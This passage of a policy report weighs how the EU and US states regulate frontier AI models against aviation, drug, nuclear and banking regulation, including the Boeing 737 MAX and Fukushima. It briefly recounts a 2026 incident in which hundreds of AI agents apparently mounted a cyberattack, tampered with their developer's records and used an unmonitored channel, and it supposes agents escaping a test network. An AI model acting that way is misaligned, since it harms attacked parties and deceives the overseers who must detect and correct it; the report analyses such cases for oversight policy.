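In September, the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called the agents' behaviour alarming. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they asked the leading developers to negotiate a shared framework for the pace of development, with outside verification. They proposed it as a supplement to legislation because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

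| Question | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the law apply in July 2026? | Yes, but without enforcement powers | Yes | No |
| Were the models covered? | GPT-5.6 Sol probably; the prototype is disputed | Both, if above 10^26 operations | Both, on the same condition, had the laws been in force |
| Did the developer have to test groups of agents? | Not expressly | Only if its framework promised it | Same as California |
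| Was the attack reportable? | Yes under the Code, if the Act applied | Arguable, under the deception clause | Same as California |
| When was a report due, counting from 20 July? | 25 July | 4 August, if reportable | 23 July, had the laws been in force |
| Did OpenAI notify the regulator? | Yes, though the form is unclear | No public record | No duty yet |

### Changing one fact at a time

If half of the 700 agents had run on a model from company B, both companies would have to report under the Code, but each would hold only its own records, so reconstructing the attack would require both to cooperate. Reporting duties in the US states could change because the deception clause concerns a model that deceives *its own* developer. If company B's agents had tampered only with OpenAI's records, company B might have nothing to report.

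Suppose a security firm had bought access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the firm's agents had escaped from its test network. OpenAI could no longer call this research on an unreleased model, so its duty to report in the EU would be clearer once it learned of the attack. The firm would have no duty under Article 55. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the separate duty in Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and a tool for testing network security would probably not count as high-risk. In California, the firm would not be a frontier developer, and agents that deceived only the firm would not have deceived OpenAI, so the state might receive no report from either company.

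If the attack had caused more than $1 billion in property damage, it would almost certainly be a critical safety incident in California. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, since OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. OpenAI could hardly avoid the threshold by dividing the loss between its two models, because the research model drove most of the attack. In the EU, the harm to property would almost certainly count as serious, but the five-day deadline and the dispute over whether the Act covers a prototype in testing would remain.

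## The regulated unit in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and finance

Regulators in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and finance have had to decide whether to regulate a part, a finished product or a company, when a change needs new approval, and who must assess the parts together. Aviation is the closest comparison for a model inside a product, because regulators approve an engine separately and it then becomes part of an aircraft. Finance is a closer comparison for the Hugging Face attack, where the danger came from many agents acting together.

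### Aviation's separate approvals

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues several approvals before an airline can carry passengers. A type certificate approves a design. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building aircraft to that design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The airline needs its own certificate, which depends partly on maintenance and crew training.

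The FAA also certifies engines and major components as products, according to Elias's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). An engine maker can therefore sell one certified engine to several aircraft manufacturers, much as an AI developer sells one model to many firms.

The manufacturer of an aircraft with a certified engine must still show that the aircraft is safe when it applies for its own type certificate, because the engine's certificate does not establish this. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, approval of a major engine change covers only the configuration on which the applicant made the change, unless the applicant names other configurations and shows that it is compatible with them.

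Aviation rules require the company that puts an aircraft together to assess the whole aircraft. A firm that builds a coding agent on another developer's model normally has no comparable duty under Chapter V of the AI Act.

### When a changed aircraft needs new approval

The American rules sort design changes by how much they affect the product.

| Change | Test | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
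| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness | Use an approval method acceptable to the FAA, which may not require submitting data first |
| Major but not significant | Any larger effect that does not meet the tests below | Show that the change and the areas it affects comply, with older versions of the rules allowed |
| Significant | For example, the general configuration changes, or the assumptions used for certification are no longer valid | Show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the latest rules, with some exceptions |
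| Substantial | So extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance" | Apply for a new type certificate |

The last test is in section 21.19 of the rules (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*). The test for a significant change is in section 21.101, known as the Changed Product Rule.

A change can also have a second classification. If a new propeller has no appreciable effect on airworthiness but makes a small aircraft louder, it is a minor change and also an "acoustical change", for which the manufacturer may have to meet noise standards. There are similar classifications for emissions and fuel efficiency. In a comparable way, the EU Code lets a new model version count as similarly safe for one risk but not for another.

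The distinction between significant and other changes matters because safety rules become stricter over time, and a manufacturer that keeps amending an old certificate would prefer to keep using the old rules. By default, section 21.101 applies the rules in force on the date of the application. An applicant can use an earlier version if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area, or if the latest version would be impractical or would not materially improve safety.

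The FAA issued its final rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, in 2000 because manufacturers were making fewer completely new designs. In a 1997 proposal, the FAA described how a series of small amendments could produce a model substantially different from the original.

When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it must consider the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". This rule addresses the problem of a developer making ten small releases and comparing each one only with the last. If the FAA applies it well, an aircraft manufacturer can't make a large redesign count as insignificant by splitting it into ten applications.

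The rule requires the applicant to examine only the change and the areas it affects. The 2000 version required the applicant to show that the "changed product" complied, which could mean the whole aircraft. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this requirement. A follow-up notice, the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), explained that the purpose had always been to evaluate the change and its effect on the product, without certifying the entire product again.

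This saves a lot of work. An airline that wants new seats should not have to pay for another test of the landing gear. But the outcome then depends on how well someone identifies the affected areas.

### Assessing an aircraft's systems together

A separate rule, section 25.1309, covers how an airliner's systems work together. The 2019 text in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* required manufacturers to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems". Any failure that would prevent a safe landing had to be extremely improbable, which the FAA has long interpreted in its guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

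Manufacturers usually show this with a system safety assessment. They list what could go wrong, classify each failure by severity, and work out which combinations of failures could cause it.

In an invented example, an aircraft's main valve and its backup each fail about once in 100,000 flight hours, and losing both would cause a crash. If mechanics test the backup only every 1,000 hours, it will have an undetected fault about 0.5% of the time. The chance of losing both valves is then about 5 in 100 million per flight hour, which is 50 times too high. If the crew tests the backup before every two-hour flight, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 billion. The valves are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at them could not tell whether the aircraft was safe.

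The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules for hidden failures. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. They must also assess how a failed system could affect the aircraft's structure. The FAA explained that electronics and flight controls are much more integrated than in 1970, when it set the earlier criteria. It added that different standards for different systems could leave a hazard that none of them covers.

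### What assessors missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967. The MAX was its 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

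The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and had redesigned housings. They tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing compensated partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of two sensors showed too high an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this but the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

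On both flights, one sensor gave a false high reading. On the flight in Indonesia, the plane automatically commanded the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes.

Boeing had tested an unwanted activation of MCAS in a flight simulator by moving the simulated tail surface directly, without simulating a cause, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off warnings that the test pilots did not experience: a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

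Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counteract it. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements for MCAS would be. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, later said those assumptions did not match what crews experienced when several alarms went off at once.

After the second crash, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is clear evidence that a regulator can follow its rule on changes and still miss a dangerous combination of them. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The process worked for separate changes, but it did not deal adequately with cumulative effects,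 the integration of systems or human behaviour, and it did not require anyone to analyse all interactions at the level of the aircraft.

JATR found the same fragmentation elsewhere:

- Boeing first designed MCAS for one kind of high-speed turn and later extended it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. It did not consistently update its safety documents to match.
- The documents it gave the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function.
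- It reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking in enough detail that they still applied.
- Someone removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

The rule on changes was one of several causes. JATR also found that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing staff and knew too little about MCAS to judge that work independently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An assessment of the aircraft alone might not have revealed these failures by the company and its regulator.

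A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes either. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and FAA guidance supported them. Boeing could have reassessed every part of the aircraft and still tested MCAS without the alarms. Assessing a larger unit helps only if the test conditions are also realistic, and realistic conditions for the MAX had to include the crew.

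### Attempts to reform the Changed Product Rule

JATR members recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. The work would be proportional to that effect, so the airline with new seats would still not have to retest the landing gear.

In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to review the rule with this aim and to consider whether there should be a date after which a manufacturer could no longer amend an old certificate. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), written by an international working group, reports that the research organisation MITRE assessed the costs and benefits and advised against a fixed limit. MITRE preferred to identify the standards most critical to safety and allow less negotiation over those. The working group agreed.

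The work continued in 2026. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) asked an advisory committee to ensure that guidance covers the whole-aircraft perspective. The committee reported in July in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

Its most useful proposal for AI is a way to find the areas a change affects. The committee distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. A direct effect is an intentional alteration, such as new software logic. An indirect effect occurs when the alteration makes an unchanged part work under different conditions, as when a new engine shakes an old fuel pump harder than the previous engine did. In both cases, the earlier finding that the part complies is no longer valid.

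The committee wants applicants to repeat this search as the design develops, because finding an indirect effect late can badly delay a project. It also accepted criticism that its first proposal had mixed two questions. An applicant must decide what the change affects before arguing that complying with the latest rule would be impractical. Otherwise, the cost of a test could influence whether the applicant admits that the test is relevant.

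When a model gains command-line access, its trained network is like the old fuel pump. The network is unchanged but now works under different conditions, so its earlier test results may no longer apply. But on the narrow reading of "substantially modified" in the US state laws, an unchanged network needs no new report.

Another proposal would have the FAA compare a changed product with a "reference type design" when deciding whether the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The FAA's working group had defined this as the design that received the initial certificate, or a later one if the whole aircraft had met the latest rules without exceptions. The comparison would prevent a long series of derivatives from repeatedly moving the baseline.

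The binding text has changed less. As of 17 August 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the rule in the eCFR was still limited to the change and the areas it affects.

### Medicine: a product for a use

Drug regulators approve a product for specific uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, approves a medicine for stated conditions, doses and patients. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but the manufacturer may not promote it for them without further approval, which usually requires new trials. A regulator can therefore accept a molecule as a cancer treatment but reject the same molecule as a headache remedy.

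Under 21 CFR 314.70, changes to an approved drug, such as a new manufacturing process, fall into three categories. If a change has substantial potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs approval in advance. If the potential is moderate, the manufacturer must notify the FDA and can often proceed unless the agency objects. If it is minimal, the manufacturer can describe the change in an annual report.

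Patients often take several medicines at once, so drug companies have to consider how their drugs interact with other companies' products. The main international guideline on this is ICH M12, adopted in May 2024 by the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and industry groups. The guideline is not law, but a company that ignored it would have difficulty getting a drug approved.

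Under ICH M12, a company examines both how other drugs change the level of its drug in the body and how its drug changes the levels of others. It normally starts with laboratory tests to find which enzymes break the drug down and which the drug blocks or stimulates. If an enzyme accounts for at least a quarter of the drug's elimination, the company should generally study what happens in people when another drug affects that enzyme.

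The company tests its new drug with *index drugs*, whose effects on a particular enzyme are well known, and doesn't have to test it with every other medicine. Even if only 1,000 medicines existed, that would mean 999 combinations, more than any company could test. If a strong blocker of the enzyme raises the new drug's level sixfold, the company can predict problems with other strong blockers and put a warning on the label.

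This is the closest thing in the four industries to a duty to test one company's product with another's. It works because hundreds of drugs interact through a small number of enzymes and transport proteins. The guideline deals with drug levels, so it leaves out cases in which two drugs are harmful together at normal levels, such as two sedatives that together stop a patient breathing. Doctors and pharmacists have to watch for harm from the combination a patient actually takes.

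### Medical software that changes after approval

Medical devices change more often than drugs, particularly if they contain software. A manufacturer that got a device cleared by showing it was similar to one already on sale generally has to apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. For software that uses AI, FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

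A company might sell software that finds tumours in chest X-rays of adults. Under its plan, the company could release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided they still found at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. Using the software for children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The US state laws only require large frontier developers to publish their criteria for which modifications matter, whereas the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan for modifications before the manufacturer can rely on it. The FDA can do this partly because the device has a definite purpose and a measurable result. A 95% test would be much harder to write for a model that people use for programming, legal advice and chemistry.

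### Nuclear power: a design at a site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a standard reactor design separately from any plant. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a licence for a particular site, and the NRC considers earthquakes, floods and emergency plans before granting one. The NRC can reuse much of its technical review of the design, but a design that is safe inland might need better protection on a coast.

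Once a plant is running, its operator can make many changes without asking. The test is in 10 CFR 50.59. The version that the NRC adopted in 1999 requires a licence amendment if a change would do any of the following:

- increase the frequency of an accident already in the safety analysis by more than a minimal amount
- increase the likelihood that important safety equipment will malfunction by more than a minimal amount
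- increase the consequences of such an accident by more than a minimal amount
- increase the consequences of such a malfunction by more than a minimal amount
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis

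The operator makes this judgement itself, but it must keep written evaluations and send the NRC regular summaries. The fifth and sixth criteria are particularly relevant to AI because they do not depend on the size of the change. Adding a short wire that lets one fault disable two pumps could need approval, while a much larger job, such as replacing old pipes, might not. The last criterion prevents an operator from making a change look safe by choosing a more favourable risk calculation.

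"Minimal" has a numerical meaning in some cases. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, allows a change to increase an accident's radiation dose by up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the current dose is 15 units and the limit is 25, the operator can add one unit. Its next change can add only 0.9, because the gap is now nine. An operator that split a large change into ten steps of the maximum size would use up about 65% of the original gap, but no number of these steps could take the dose past the limit.

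### Several reactors at Fukushima

Risk studies of nuclear plants traditionally calculated the chance of an accident at one reactor. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 showed that this could miss the ways reactors on the same site affect each other. An earthquake and tsunami cut power across the site, which had six reactors, and the cores of three melted. Reactor 4 had no fuel in its core, but its building exploded, probably because hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed into it through shared ventilation pipes. Damage and radiation from one building also slowed work on others.

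Two reactors are much more likely to fail together if they share a cause of failure. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year and they fail independently, the chance that both suffer it in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. If a flood that occurs once in 10,000 years also has a 10% chance of damaging both, the chance of a double accident rises to about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100,000 times higher. Copies of an AI model also share causes of failure.

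After Fukushima, regulators and researchers put much more work into risk analysis for whole sites, and in 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a technical approach to it. The analysis is difficult because the number of combinations rises quickly with each added reactor. But analysts know how many reactors a site has, which pipes and power lines they share, and usually which company operates them all.

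### Finance: the firm and the firms around it

Financial regulators mainly approve and supervise companies. In the UK, a bank needs permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, and further permission to take on a new kind of regulated activity. An investor normally needs approval before acquiring 10% of a bank. The bank does not need approval for each new loan or for most new products. Supervisors continuously examine its capital, management and controls, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan use banking as a model for regulating AI developers as companies.

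Supervising each firm on its own proved insufficient in the 2008 financial crisis, when losses at some firms spread to others that had lent to them or held similar assets. Regulators responded by identifying firms whose failure would damage the whole system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the largest banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard the bank would be to replace.

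The score is roughly the bank's average share of the global total in each category. A bank with 2% of the total for size, 6% for interconnectedness, 3% for how hard it is to replace, and 2% for each of the other two categories would average 3%. The cut-off is 1.3%, so the bank would have to hold extra capital. Its interconnectedness contributes three times as much to the score as its size.

US law also allows a council of regulators to designate financial companies that are not banks. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, but a federal court overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress. The European Commission could face similar arguments if it designated an AI model because of its reach without showing that the model was dangerous.

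Designating a firm does not show how it would behave in a crisis alongside others, and an ordinary stress test only partly shows this. Each bank calculates its losses in the same imaginary recession, and the regulator checks whether it would have enough capital left. A bank might report that it would survive by selling bonds, but their price would collapse if every other firm sold at the same time.

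The Bank of England tested this directly in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from 2023 to November 2024. About 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses, each described what they would do in a sudden market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of these actions, then ran a second round so that the firms could respond to each other's behaviour.

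The exercise showed that some firms expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend to them. Neither side would have discovered this by testing itself. Two AI developers could make a similar mistake if each relied on the other's agent to refuse harmful requests.

### The four industries compared

| Industry | What the regulator approves | When a change needs approval | Who assesses the parts together |
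|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The design, the production system, each aircraft and the operator, with separate approval for engines | Depends on the effect on airworthiness; a new type certificate only for the most extensive changes | The aircraft manufacturer, under the regulator's supervision |
| Medicine | A drug or device for a stated use | Depends on the potential effect on safety or effectiveness; device makers can agree some changes in advance | The drug company for common types of interaction; doctors and pharmacists for the individual patient |
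| Nuclear power | A reactor design, and a plant at a site | When the change fails any of the eight criteria | The plant's operator, increasingly for all reactors on a site |
| Finance | The firm and its regulated activities | New activities or owners, but not most products | The firm for its own business; the central bank for the system |

Regulation in all four fields covers more than one unit. In each field, at least one easily identified thing, such as an engine or a company, needs approval, and someone must also consider how that thing interacts with its surroundings.

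### Who has drawn these comparisons for AI

*Safe Before Sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends borrowing from the FDA by requiring developers of the most advanced models to pass approval gates and prove that their models are safe. This approach is attractive because the FDA sees evidence before a product reaches the public, whereas the American state laws let a developer release a model without anyone's permission.

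Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model can't see. The same email asking someone to click on a link could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. They conclude that defences should mostly be placed outside the model, for example in email filters. If they are right, approving a general-purpose model without specifying a use would be quite different from approving a drug for a specific use.

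Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that traditional safety methods start from the conditions in which a system will operate, which are not defined for general-purpose models. She proposes specifying an operating domain first and assessing the risk within it.

These objections are strong against copying a whole regime but weaker against testing a model for a few extreme abilities. A regulator can find out whether a model can break into a defended network without knowing every use of the model, but it must decide which tools the model will have during the test.

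### Stable designs

An airliner's design changes slowly enough for a long investigation. Under section 21.101 of the eCFR, an application to change a design can remain valid for five years, while an AI developer may release several versions of a model in one year. If an AI regulator's investigation took as long as one in aviation, customers would have moved to a different model before it finished.

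An AI developer can store an exact copy of a model and run it thousands of times in a simulated environment at little cost, which nobody can do with an airliner or a bank. The model is therefore stable enough to test. Its tools and instructions are less stable, because customers can change them at any time without telling the developer.

Aviation and nuclear power also have decades of failure records. The valve calculation depends on knowing how often a valve fails. There is no comparable figure for how often an AI agent will deceive its user, and the rate may change with the next version.

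### Known interfaces

In the older industries, the parts interact in a limited number of ways. An engine is attached to a particular wing and sends known signals to the cockpit. Drugs interact through shared enzymes, reactors through shared pipes, and banks through contracts that state how much each owes the other.

AI agents can interact through any text that one writes and another reads. A diagram of the approved connections would not have included the channel that the agents used in the Hugging Face attack. Developers can control part of the interface by logging ordinary tool requests and restricting network access, but they can't yet list all the ways a message might change what the receiving agent does.

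The index drugs suggest a partial solution. A group of developers or a public body could maintain a small set of reference agents, for example one that asks for help with an attack, one that passes on false information and one that obeys every request. Developers would test each new model with these agents before release, instead of testing every pair of commercial products. But nobody has found an equivalent of the enzymes. A chemist has good reason to predict the effect of one strong enzyme blocker from that of another, but a model that resists one manipulative agent might still give in to the next.

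### Someone who can see the whole

An aircraft manufacturer and a nuclear operator each control an assembled product, so the law can require them to assess it. The vendor of a coding agent is in much the same position and could test the whole product even if it did not train the model. Aviation would be a reasonable precedent for requiring the vendor to do so, though a small vendor would need test results and technical help from the model's developer, as an aircraft manufacturer gets from the engine maker.

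No company is in that position when agents from several vendors interact on the open internet. That case resembles the financial system, where each firm knows its own plans and only the central bank can compare them. The Bank of England could run its exercise because it already supervised many of the participants, understood their markets and could protect their confidential information.

The EU's AI Office has some of these advantages, since it can compare different developers' Model Reports. It could also ask developers how their agents would respond to each other in a common scenario. But it would lack information about the many vendors that build agents without training models, and it has far less experience with groups of agents than central banks have with markets. A first exercise might have to be small, with a few developers running their agents together on an isolated network in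 a scenario the AI Office chooses.
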